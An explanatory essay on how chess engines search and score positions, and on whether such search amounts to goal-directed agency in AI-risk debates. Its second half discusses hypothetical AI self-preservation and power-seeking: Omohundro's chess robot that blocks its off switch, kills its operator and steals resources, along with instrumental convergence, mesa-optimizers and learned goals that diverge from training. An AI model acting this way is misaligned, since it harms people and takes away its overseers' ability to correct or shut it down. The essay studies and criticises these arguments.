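# When search with a learned evaluation function amounts to goal-directed agency

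## How a program chooses a move by searching and scoring positions

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Strong engines all work in roughly the same way. They generate positions that could arise over the next several moves, score them, and play the first move of the best line they have found. To an opponent, such an engine seems to want to win. Some people who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence accept this appearance and treat the chess engine as the simplest clear case of a machine that pursues a goal. Critics answer that an engine has no goal at all, or none beyond the game. Who is right depends partly on what a goal is and partly on how the engine chooses its move.

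A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In chess, it includes the placement of the pieces, the side to move, and some facts the board does not show, such as whether each player may still castle. A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For example, "always capture the most valuable piece you can" is a policy. A *model* is whatever a system uses to predict which state follows from an action. Chess engines usually don't have to learn a model, because the rules of chess fix the result of every move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program that learned its own.

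*Search* means generating possible future states from the current one and comparing them before choosing an action. A chess program cannot search every line to the end of the game, where it would only need to tell apart wins, draws and losses, because there are too many possible states. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number at around 10<sup>47</sup>. The program therefore stops early and applies an *evaluation function* (or value function), a rule that gives a state a number, usually an estimate of how well things will turn out from there.

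### Minimax: a worked example

Chess programmers count moves in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. Suppose White is to move and material is level. The evaluation function counts material in pawns, with a queen worth nine, and adds or subtracts a little for how active the pieces are. Positive scores favour White. To keep the example small, White has three candidate moves and Black has two replies to each.

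| White's move | Score right after it | After Black's reply 1 | After Black's reply 2 | Minimax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a defended pawn | +1.0 | −8.0 (Black takes the queen) | +1.1 | −8.0 |
| Knight to the centre | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Rook's pawn forward | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

A program that looked one ply ahead would take the pawn, because +1.0 is the highest number in the second column. Minimax assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so it gives each White move the score of that reply. White then picks the move with the highest such score, which is the knight move, at +0.2. A deeper search repeats this step from the final positions back to the present one, taking the maximum where White is to move and the minimum where Black is. The one-ply and two-ply searches use the same evaluation function, so they choose different moves only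 because they search to different depths.

Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by about thirty, since a typical position has about that many legal moves. Alpha-beta pruning skips many of these positions without changing the result. Once the program has found that the knight move secures at least +0.2, it can reject the queen capture as soon as it finds the reply that scores −8.0, without examining the other reply.

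### Hand-written and learned evaluation

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free, open-source engine. The program turned each position into a list of features that its developers had chosen, including material, the squares the pieces stood on, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. Each feature had a weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The score was the weighted sum, v(s, w) = φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is the list of features for the position s and w is the list of weights.

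Such a sum is reliable only in quiet positions, those with no captures or checks pending. The queen capture gets +1.0, for example, because the sum scores the position just before the queen is taken. Stockfish dealt with this by playing out the pending tactics in a small extra search before applying the function.

In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a small neural network to score positions. They call it an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, because a single move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. Like the old weighted sum, the network assigns a number to a position, and alpha-beta search uses that number as before. Stockfish kept both kinds of evaluation for a while, until the developers removed the hand-written one in version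 16.1. Developers no longer choose a value for a pair of bishops, because training sets the numbers inside the network and any contribution the bishops make to a score is spread across them.

For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team trained the evaluation function on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong network from a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero.

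### Search guided by a policy

Leela is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind. In both, a neural network takes a position s and produces two outputs: a probability for each move, which is the policy, and an estimate v of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both outputs guide Monte Carlo tree search. The name comes from earlier programs that scored a position by playing random games from it, whereas AlphaZero uses the network's estimate.

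The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and repeats the same cycle, which its designers call a simulation, hundreds or thousands of times:

1. Starting at the root, the program follows moves down the tree, choosing at each position by the selection rule below, until it arrives at a position it has not yet scored.
2. The network evaluates that position. Its policy output gives a probability to each move available there, and its value output gives the position a score. If the game is over, the rules supply the score.
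3. The program carries the score back up the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and the score enters that move's running average, with its sign flipped at each ply because what is good for one player is bad for the other.
4. When the time or the number of simulations runs out, the program plays the move from the root that has the most visits.

Silver and colleagues put the selection rule in words: favour a move with a low visit count, a high probability and a high average value. The Leela Chess Zero developers use a version known as PUCT. In its standard form, the program follows the move a that has the highest

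**Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))**

where

- s is the position from which the program is choosing, and a is a move available there;
- Q(s, a) is the average of all the scores that simulations have brought back after playing a from s, seen from the side of the player to move;
- P(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to a;
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a from s;
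- N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s;
- c is a positive number, set by the developers, that fixes how much weight exploration gets.

The term after the plus sign is the exploration bonus. It starts high for moves with a high policy probability, shrinks each time the search tries the move, and slowly rises again while the search tries other moves.

The three moves of the earlier example show the rule at work. Say the policy is badly wrong about the position and gives the queen capture a probability of 0.6. The first simulation through that move ends immediately after the capture and brings back +0.20. The next six run into the loss of the queen and bring back −0.85 each, so the average falls to −0.70. With c set to 1, the position after 100 simulations might be this:

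| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | 0.6 | 7 | −0.70 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| Knight to the centre | 0.3 | 86 | +0.05 | 0.034 | 0.084 |
| Rook's pawn forward | 0.1 | 7 | −0.06 | 0.125 | 0.065 |

The next simulation goes through the knight move, and if the search stops here, the engine plays it. The move the policy rated highest received seven of the hundred visits. The result is close to that of minimax, although no step takes a minimum over Black's replies. At Black's turns, the search applies the same rule from Black's side, so Black's strong replies accumulate visits and come to dominate the average.

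Guidance of this kind makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish at the time examined 70 million. In a 100-game match between them, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish has since become faster, and its developers say version 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

### Training the two outputs

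AlphaZero began with random numbers in its network and no chess knowledge except the rules. It played games against itself, choosing each move by the search just described, and training then adjusted the network to bring its outputs closer to two targets. Leela's developers follow the same scheme, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes for a recent version of Leela's network.

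The policy is trained to match each move's share of the search's visits at the root. In the example above, training would push the policy from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards 0.07, 0.86 and 0.07. The policy thus learns to produce immediately an answer that took the search a hundred simulations to reach. The next search starts from this better policy, so it can look further along the most promising lines.

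The value output has the final result of the game as its target. Silver and colleagues combined the two in one quantity for training to minimise:

**l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²**

Here z is the result (+1, 0 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the list of visit shares from the search, and p is the list of policy probabilities. The first term is smallest when v matches z, and the second is smallest when p matches π. The last term penalizes large values among the network's parameters θ, and its constant c is different from the c in the selection rule.

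The first term counts both a narrow win and a win by a queen as +1, so nothing in the training rewards a larger margin. Because the results come from games in which the program played both sides, v estimates how the game will end if both sides play as the program did, not how good the position is in itself. A position with a forced win can therefore have a low value if the program regularly misses the win.

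Leela has since departed from AlphaZero in some details. Haque (2021), in *Road to Perfection*, describes a value output that gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and another output that predicts how many plies remain. Haque also reports that the networks Leela used in tournaments had learned from games that other Leela networks had played, and were stronger than those networks.

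AlphaZero uses the same algorithm to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and *Learning to Play* credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. Only the algorithm is general, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

### The leading engines at the end of 2026

Stockfish is the leading chess engine. It beat a newer engine called Reckless by 59 points to 41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's Season 29, which ended in April 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. This was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row. Leela, which had lost the previous six season finals, did not reach this one. Stockfish's version 19 then gained up to 44 Elo points (the standard measure of playing strength) over version 18 in the developers'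 own tests.

The top engines are close in strength in some variants. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Reckless 8 points ahead of Stockfish 18 at Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position, with an uncertainty of about 8 points. The list did not yet include Stockfish 19. Sandmann and colleagues call Leela the strongest neural chess engine, which is true only if "neural" excludes Stockfish, which also scores positions with a network.

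### Training signal, value estimate and choice of move

The common claim that an engine "maximises its chance of winning" conflates three things that are found in different places and can vary independently.

The *training signal* is what the training procedure compares the network's output with. For Leela's value output, it is the result of a finished game. This signal is used only before the engine is released, so when a finished copy of Leela wins a tournament game, the win doesn't change the network. The *value estimate* is the number the network computes for one position, both during training and afterwards, and it may be badly wrong. The *rule that picks the action* turns many such estimates into one move. Stockfish plays the move with the best minimax score, and Leela plays the move with the most visits.

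Stockfish is trained partly on value estimates from Leela's network, which shows that the first two can be separated. The second and third can also differ within a single search. If time runs out just after Leela's search finds a promising move, that move may have an average value of +0.10 from three visits, and Leela will still play the more visited move, which has an average of +0.05 from 86 visits.

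A program can also choose moves using the network alone, without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela's policy output alone reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, and they found that the policy does some look-ahead of its own. A program that plays this way uses no value estimate when it moves, but its policy learned to imitate searches that did.

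## What arguments about AI risk need a goal to be

Much of the debate about chess programs and goals goes back to an imaginary chess-playing robot in *The basic AI drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro used the robot to argue that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. Unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist any attempt to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources. In a talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro likened the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

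Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sets out the reasoning in more detail. The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. This one rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot takes the action a with the highest expected utility:

**EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)**

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the robot does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. An unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing anyone from unplugging it becomes an *instrumental subgoal*, one the robot pursues only because it helps to reach a further goal. If the operator keeps trying, the robot does better still by killing the operator, since the utility function includes no penalty for murder. The robot also has a motive to break into computers, because more computing power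 would improve its play, and to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. It would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces each of these drives to a conditional. For example, if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play without power, then it should try to stay on. The conditional is hard to dispute, but people disagree about which machines satisfy the "if" clause.

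### Four premises

The prediction that the robot will guard its off switch rests on four premises:

1. The robot picks its actions by their expected effect on a goal.
2. Its options include actions that affect its own operation, such as blocking the switch.
3. Its model represents those effects, so it predicts fewer wins if someone turns it off.
4. The goal makes those actions worth taking.

Suppose the robot will win 1,000 games over the next year if it stays on, and there is a 0.5 probability that its operator will switch it off tonight. Blocking the switch would lower that probability to 0.1, but the robot would win five fewer games because of the time lost.

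| Version of the robot | Value of playing on | Value of blocking the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 wins | 0.9 × 1,000 − 5 = 895 wins | Block the switch |
| It can choose only chess moves | 500 wins | Not an option | Play on |
| Its model leaves out the switch | 1,000 wins | 1,000 − 5 = 995 wins | Play on |
| Its goal is to win the current game, which ends before tonight | 0.80 chance of winning | 0.75 chance, because it loses thinking time | Play on |

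A robot that took its moves from a fixed list would not fit in the table, since it compares no expected results. Such a comparison determines what the robot does only if the goal is part of the rule that picks the action. A target used only in training is not enough. The goal also has to concern outcomes, because a rule like "castle early" can shape a player's moves without any comparison of futures. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, adds two conditions. The system's plans must drive its behaviour, so being able to plan is not enough, and the system must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out.

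A system's *domain* is the set of states and actions it can represent and choose among. Stockfish's domain consists of chess positions and legal moves, so it cannot choose to block an off switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes the stronger claim that a chess program's goal has no meaning off the board.

Giving a system more options would make no difference if its model left out the system itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the term *situational awareness* for the skill of using knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances to choose actions. A system with a lot of this skill would take into account, for example, that it runs on physical hardware, or what its human supervisors will object to. Stockfish's model is the rules of chess, which contain nothing about hardware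 or supervisors. Carlsmith points out that a system could have all the relevant knowledge and still never consider a plan for seizing power.

The goal must also reach far enough into the future. In response to Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", Ngo and colleagues observe that survival is useful to the coffee-fetcher only until the coffee arrives. Their concern is with *broadly-scoped goals*, which apply to long timeframes, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, which might benefit from extra computing power but may not have time to steal it. Omohundro's chess robot has a broad goal because it is meant to win as many games as possible. Leela's value output estimates the result of only one game. Even if that estimate amounts to a goal, it gives Leela no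 reason to preserve itself for later games.

What the goal refers to also matters. Omohundro warns against telling a chess robot to maximize the number in its memory that counts its wins, because it could then raise the number without playing. A robot with this goal might still guard its off switch, since it needs power to keep the number high, but it would have no reason to play chess.

### From useful to pursued

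Omohundro's list of drives is an early form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis. According to Bostrom, certain things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad uses the name Goal Realization for the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals, and Goal Pursuit for the claim that agents will seek power. Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because agents have several goals at once. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Fears of catastrophe depend on the still stronger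 claim that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

This objection does not apply to the chess robot, but only because Omohundro gave it a single goal. Its utility function counts only wins, so no harm to anyone can outweigh an extra win. A second goal can change the result. If the robot in the table also counted interference with its operator as a loss equal to 400 wins, blocking the switch would be worth 495 and playing on would be worth 500.

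Carlsmith makes this comparison more generally, between the best plan for seizing power and the best alternative. The result depends on how satisfied the system would be with the alternative, how much it values what the power would bring, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get there, and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith's example is an employee who would have a 50% chance of success if she tried to steal $10 million from her company. She may want the money badly and still not try, because she likes her job, objects to lying or fears prison. Some of these restraints would be weaker for an AI system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways, because failure would be unlikely and the system could probably find a route it didn't object to.

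Ngo and colleagues doubt that good goals will reliably hold bad ones in check, because a system may learn the good goals inaccurately. They describe a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will probably find some that the system considers honest but we don't.

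Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room from which it can reach any of three others and stay there. If we assign four different values to the outcomes at random, the best outcome will be one of the three reached through the room three times out of four, so most assignments favour staying on.

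Thorstad's reply is to replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. If seven of the ten possible outcomes are Dreamland states in which the agent only counts sheep, the best outcome will be in Dreamland seven times out of ten. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. Accepting this conclusion implies that there is an easy way to make AI safe, but objecting that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same means giving up counting states as a guide to behaviour.

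Thorstad also argues that the theorem does not show what any particular agent will do, since an agent acts on the values it has and not on a random reshuffling of them. The theorem would matter if training could easily have produced one of the reshuffled versions, but Thorstad sees little reason to think so for capable systems with reasonable training. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, make a related point in their survey of these arguments. They argue that the risk depends on whether power would serve the goals that future systems actually have, which may not be typical of all possible goals. This seems right, and it makes the dispute about training rather than mathematics, but the evidence about training is still thin. Thorstad's evidence includes asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster.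 The model refused, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act.

### The properties of a safety-relevant goal

The robot argument therefore needs much more than a number that a program tries to make large. It needs a *safety-relevant goal*, which has the following properties:

- It concerns outcomes in the world, beyond the positions of a game.
- It persists across situations. The system keeps steering towards the same kind of outcome when circumstances change and when one task gives way to the next.
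- It guides a system that can represent and affect its own operation and resources.

Omohundro stipulates that his robot has the kind of goal that arguments about AI risk need. Thorstad and Carlsmith show that whether a system acts on such a goal also depends on its other goals and its chances of success. The argument for catastrophe depends on the system seeking power, but *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on what the term should mean, treats seeking power as a consequence of goal-directed behaviour, not its defining feature. A system could therefore have a safety-relevant goal and never seek power, perhaps because it has no opportunity.

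### Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour that anyone can observe. MIRI is a nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. MIRI calls a system's behaviour goal-oriented if the system keeps changing the world to bring about a particular long-term result, even if it has no desires or emotions.

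MIRI makes three observations about Stockfish. It plays to win, and nothing its opponent does will make it go easy out of fairness or mercy. It is flexible about means, so when an opponent blocks one line of attack, it immediately finds another. It also anticipates obstacles and carries out long, inventive plans.

The first two descriptions of Stockfish's play are accurate because the engine runs a new search at every turn with the same evaluation function. Its choices adapt to the position while the standard for judging them stays fixed. "Carrying out plans" is a looser description, because Stockfish follows a plan only as long as each new search produces the same one.

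MIRI makes the broader claim that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. A complex task in a large world full of surprises requires skill at foreseeing and getting round obstacles, and a disposition to keep going. MIRI notes that people who found ChatGPT not very goal-oriented also found it bad at long projects, such as writing a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and takes both observations to describe the same limitation. An AI system that is good at long projects will treat anything that stands between it and its goal as an obstacle. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, the obstacles could include a wall, a person in the way, or an attempt to shut the system down or give it a different goal.

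Stockfish is good evidence that a machine without feelings can pursue one result stubbornly and flexibly. A commenter on the post *Chess bots do not have goals* wrote that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is among legal moves. But Stockfish is no evidence about what a system would do if its options included its own off switch, because it never has that choice. MIRI does not say that Stockfish would resist shutdown, and relies on the claim about long projects to predict how a system with that choice would behave.

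### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

MIRI's Nate Soares (2023) had made the same claim at greater length in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He says that an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside.

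A strong chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because being able to win however the opponent plays means being able to steer the board into positions where the opponent is in checkmate. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree. The language models of 2023 did little that looked like wanting and were poor at long tasks, and Soares predicted that wanting and skill at long tasks would change together. Models have since become far better at long tasks.

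Soares adds that the system need not want what its developers trained it to want. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Once they invented birth control, it became clear that they had never aimed to spread their genes as such.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that a system may be very good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. He suggested asking it the same question about another quantity, Y. If it answers equally well, its skill may lie in working out which actions lead to which results, which can serve any goal. In chess search, for example, if someone reversed the sign of every score, the same procedure would look for ways to lose.

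Soares argued in an earlier comment that the world is too complicated for a single question to be enough. A full plan for a research programme in biology would have to say in advance what to do after every possible result of every experiment, including results that call for new concepts. No one could write such a plan down. Even chess is too complex for a full plan. At about thirty moves per position, a plan covering every possible reply over the opponent's next ten turns would have 30<sup>10</sup> branches, or about 590 trillion. A useful adviser must therefore repeatedly look at what has happened and re-aim, or recommend putting another reasoner in charge that does. Soares thinks we should worry about the goals of whichever system does the re-aiming.

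Others in the discussion replied that a person can ask the question again at every step, and that the system may then want only to give a good answer each time. Suppose a system works on a six-month project, and a human reviewer rates each hour's work by how promising it looks. This training would favour actions that look good to the reviewer within the hour, and the system might have no wants that extend to the end of the project. One participant pointed out that companies achieve long-run aims through employees who mostly want to please their bosses. Another answered that there is still plenty of wanting in such a company. The first agreed, but said that the danger depends on how far into the future those wants extend.

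The argument from complexity shows that if a person and an AI system together reach a distant target despite many surprises, some part of the arrangement must keep to that target. It does not show that the AI system is that part. For example, a player who consults an engine at every move intends to win the tournament, but the engine only chooses one move at a time.

A reviewer of Soares's post accepted the link between long tasks and wanting, but denied that it made disaster inevitable, because a system could also want to act with integrity, and this could outweigh its other wants when they conflict. This is the same point as Thorstad's bank robbery example. Soares's definition allows it, since a system can reliably steer towards an outcome and still refuse some ways of getting there.

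### Definitions that look inside the system

Soares deliberately leaves open how a system produces its behaviour. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) instead call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". External behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search because its designer did the searching. In their terms, the cap has a purpose but no goal. They say the same of most image classifiers, and of plants, which follow rules that evolution selected.

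"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts the procedure that trains a neural network as an optimizer, because the procedure searches through possible settings of the network for those that score well. The paper also counts the hard-coded tree search in programs that play chess and Go. If training produces a network that itself searches, the paper calls the network a *mesa-optimizer* and whatever it searches for its *mesa-objective*. The training procedure and the network can have different objectives. Suppose a training procedure rewards a program for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The program may learn to head for doors or for red things, and no one will be able to tell which until it encounters a blue door.

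Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. By this definition, even a brick has a behavioural objective, which is to behave as a brick does. This is a version of a familiar objection to purely behavioural accounts, that any behaviour fits some utility function.

Ngo and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a system plans towards *internally-represented goals* if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their main example is PlaNet, a program that learned a model of its surroundings and a second model that predicts reward. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward and refines the most promising sequences. If its reward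 model has learned to pick out desirable outcomes reliably, those outcomes are its goals. They also cite AlphaZero, whose network learned human chess concepts such as king safety. However, king safety is a concept about board positions, so learning it is evidence of a well-learned representation, not of a broadly-scoped goal.

Richard Ngo had earlier criticised the definition of an optimizer on two grounds. It is hard to say what is explicitly represented in a human brain, if anything is, and the definition puts a training procedure in the same class as a person making plans. Ngo proposed six capacities instead, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

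- *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choices respond to effects that are far away in space and time.
- *Coherence*: its parts work together towards the plan it judges best.
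- *Flexibility*: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

The table compares the accounts. The verdicts on bottle caps, training procedures and hard-coded chess search are from Hubinger and colleagues, and those on the calculator and the satnav are from Ngo. The other entries apply the definitions to cases their proposers did not discuss.

| System | Wants something in Soares's sense? | Optimizer, for Hubinger and colleagues? | Ngo's capacities |
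|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | None |
| Calculator | No | No | Probably none |
| Satnav that avoids traffic | To a small degree | Yes, if it searches for the best route | Some consequentialism, traces of others |
| Procedure that trains a network | To some degree | Yes | Few, and no self-awareness |
| Stockfish | Yes, on the board | Yes | Planning, consequentialism, coherence and flexibility within the game, but no self-awareness and very little scale |
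| Leela's policy without search | Yes, on the board | Only if the network searches internally | Depends on what the network computes |
| Omohundro's robot | Yes | Yes | All six |

Soares's account and Hubinger and colleagues' account each put Stockfish and Omohundro's robot in the same category. Only Ngo's list distinguishes them, because it includes self-awareness and scale, which a system needs in order to take its own off switch into account and care about games it has not yet begun. Hubinger and colleagues did not intend their definition to identify dangerous systems by itself. They worry about systems that consistently push towards an unsafe objective, and they assume that internal search is enough to make a system this consistent. They call this assumption reasonable in a footnote, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

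## Whether an evaluation function is a goal

An engine's evaluation function seems to describe its goal, because the search looks for positions with high scores.

Philosophers commonly explain an action by citing a belief and a desire. A belief is mistaken if the world doesn't match it, whereas an unmet desire isn't a mistake but may lead a person to try to change the world. By this test, Leela's value output looks like a belief. If positions the network scores at +0.8 keep ending in defeat, the estimate is wrong, and further training lowers it. Even a spectator who hopes the engine will lose can use the same number to follow the game.

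Leela's newer networks give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which makes it easier to see where a preference comes in. Suppose the engine must choose between a quiet move and a sharp one:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw counts 0 | Value if a draw counts −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Sharp | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

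On the usual scale, the quiet move is better. A player who has to win the last round to take the tournament might count a draw as a loss, and would then prefer the sharp move even though the forecasts are the same. AlphaZero's number v combines a forecast with a scale its designers chose (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), so the quantity it predicts already includes their ranking of the results.

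Even a number on such a scale does not represent a preference by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that a value of 4.3 means nothing until something relates it to a preference. In standard decision theory, multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the preferences it represents. Likewise, doubling every score in a plain minimax search and adding five would not change any moves.

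*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) challenges the division between beliefs and desires. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, usually treat a state as a neutral description and evaluate it afterwards. The paper proposes that how an agent represents states already separates what matters for its goal from what doesn't. This fits Leela fairly well. Its network learned only the features of a position that helped it predict results and the search's choices. A network trained on games that both players were trying to lose would probably have learned different ones.

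### An engine that tries to lose

A program called WorstFish has played on the chess site Lichess since 2021. It uses Stockfish 14 to find the worst move available, spending up to a tenth of a second on each legal move. According to its profile, the challenge for opponents is to lose to it.

There is more than one way to reverse an engine, and the results differ. The table below applies three sets of rules to the minimax example from the first section, in which Black had two replies to each of White's three moves. Positive scores still favour White:

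| Version | White picks | Black picks | Queen capture | Knight | Rook's pawn | White plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Highest | Lowest | −8.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Knight |
| Every score reversed | Lowest | Highest | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | Rook's pawn |
| Only White's choices reversed | Lowest | Lowest | −8.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Queen capture |

Reversing every score makes the search assume that Black is also trying to lose and so would not take the queen. Capturing the pawn would then put White ahead, which the reversed scores rate as bad. If only White's choices are reversed, the search still assumes that Black will take the queen. WorstFish reverses only the choice of the move it is about to play. Its Stockfish search assumes that both sides will play to win from then on, although WorstFish will blunder again on its next turn.

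What an engine prefers depends on both its estimates and its selection rule. All three versions use the same six estimates, so the estimates alone cannot be the goal. The rule alone doesn't determine the preference either, because an engine that picks the lowest of the original estimates behaves exactly like one that picks the highest of the reversed estimates.

Much of the program still works after the reversal. It can generate legal moves and build a tree, and alpha-beta pruning works if its bounds are swapped. Other parts are designed for games in which both sides are trying to win. The value estimates predict the results of such games, so they are a poor guide to a game where one side is throwing pieces away. Stockfish's extra search of pending captures suits players who want to capture pieces. Tables of solved endgames, which many engines consult, hold the results of perfect play by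 two sides that want to win, so they would need to be recomputed.

The policy is the part least suited to a reversed search. In Leela's selection rule, the exploration bonus is proportional to the probability the policy gives a move. If the policy gives the knight move 0.3 and a terrible blunder 0.001, the blunder gets one three-hundredth of the knight move's bonus at the same number of visits. A reversed search would therefore spend most of its early effort on strong moves, which are the least useful for losing. When Leela plays from its policy alone, there is no score to reverse. Leela could instead play the move with the lowest probability, but the policy was trained to copy the search's visits. The search gives almost no visits either to a move that loses a pawn or to one that allows checkmate, so training taught the policy little about which loses faster.

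### Clean and messy goal-directedness

*Retargeting* a system means changing the goal it pursues by changing one part of the system, while leaving its other abilities intact. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* as a way to make AI systems safe. Researchers would find the part of a network that searches and the network's own concept of the goal they want it to pursue, then connect the two. The proposal assumes that trained networks contain a search process that can take a new goal and a usable concept of that goal.

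Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the target is seldom the only part that depends on the goal. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, decides which partial route to extend using a heuristic that estimates the remaining distance, so a new destination also needs a new heuristic. Wentworth answered that programs can often generate one automatically. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works as a heuristic for any two points.

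Another commenter gave the example of making Stockfish maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. The search could use the new target, but Stockfish's specialised knowledge of which moves are likely to win would be useless, and finding an equally good substitute would probably take a separate learning process. This seems right for chess engines. AlphaZero could search so selectively because its network identified promising moves, and a reversed AlphaZero would lose much of that advantage. Wentworth's answer may still hold for systems that train on a wide variety of goals, since they would have more use for heuristics that don't depend on any one goal.

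Carlsmith names this difference in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. A system with clean goal-directedness has something like a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine", which contains its model of the world and its ability to work out how to achieve goals. Changing the goal in the slot redirects the engine. Messy goal-directedness comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, so the system's goals, beliefs and abilities are hard to separate.

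Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum and puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way through a task they have never done before, but they also grab a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar. Their values and abilities are often mixed, too. In one of Carlsmith's examples, two equally capable people apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred just enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will keep interfering. The reversed Leela has a similar handicap, because it learned what to attend to by playing to win.

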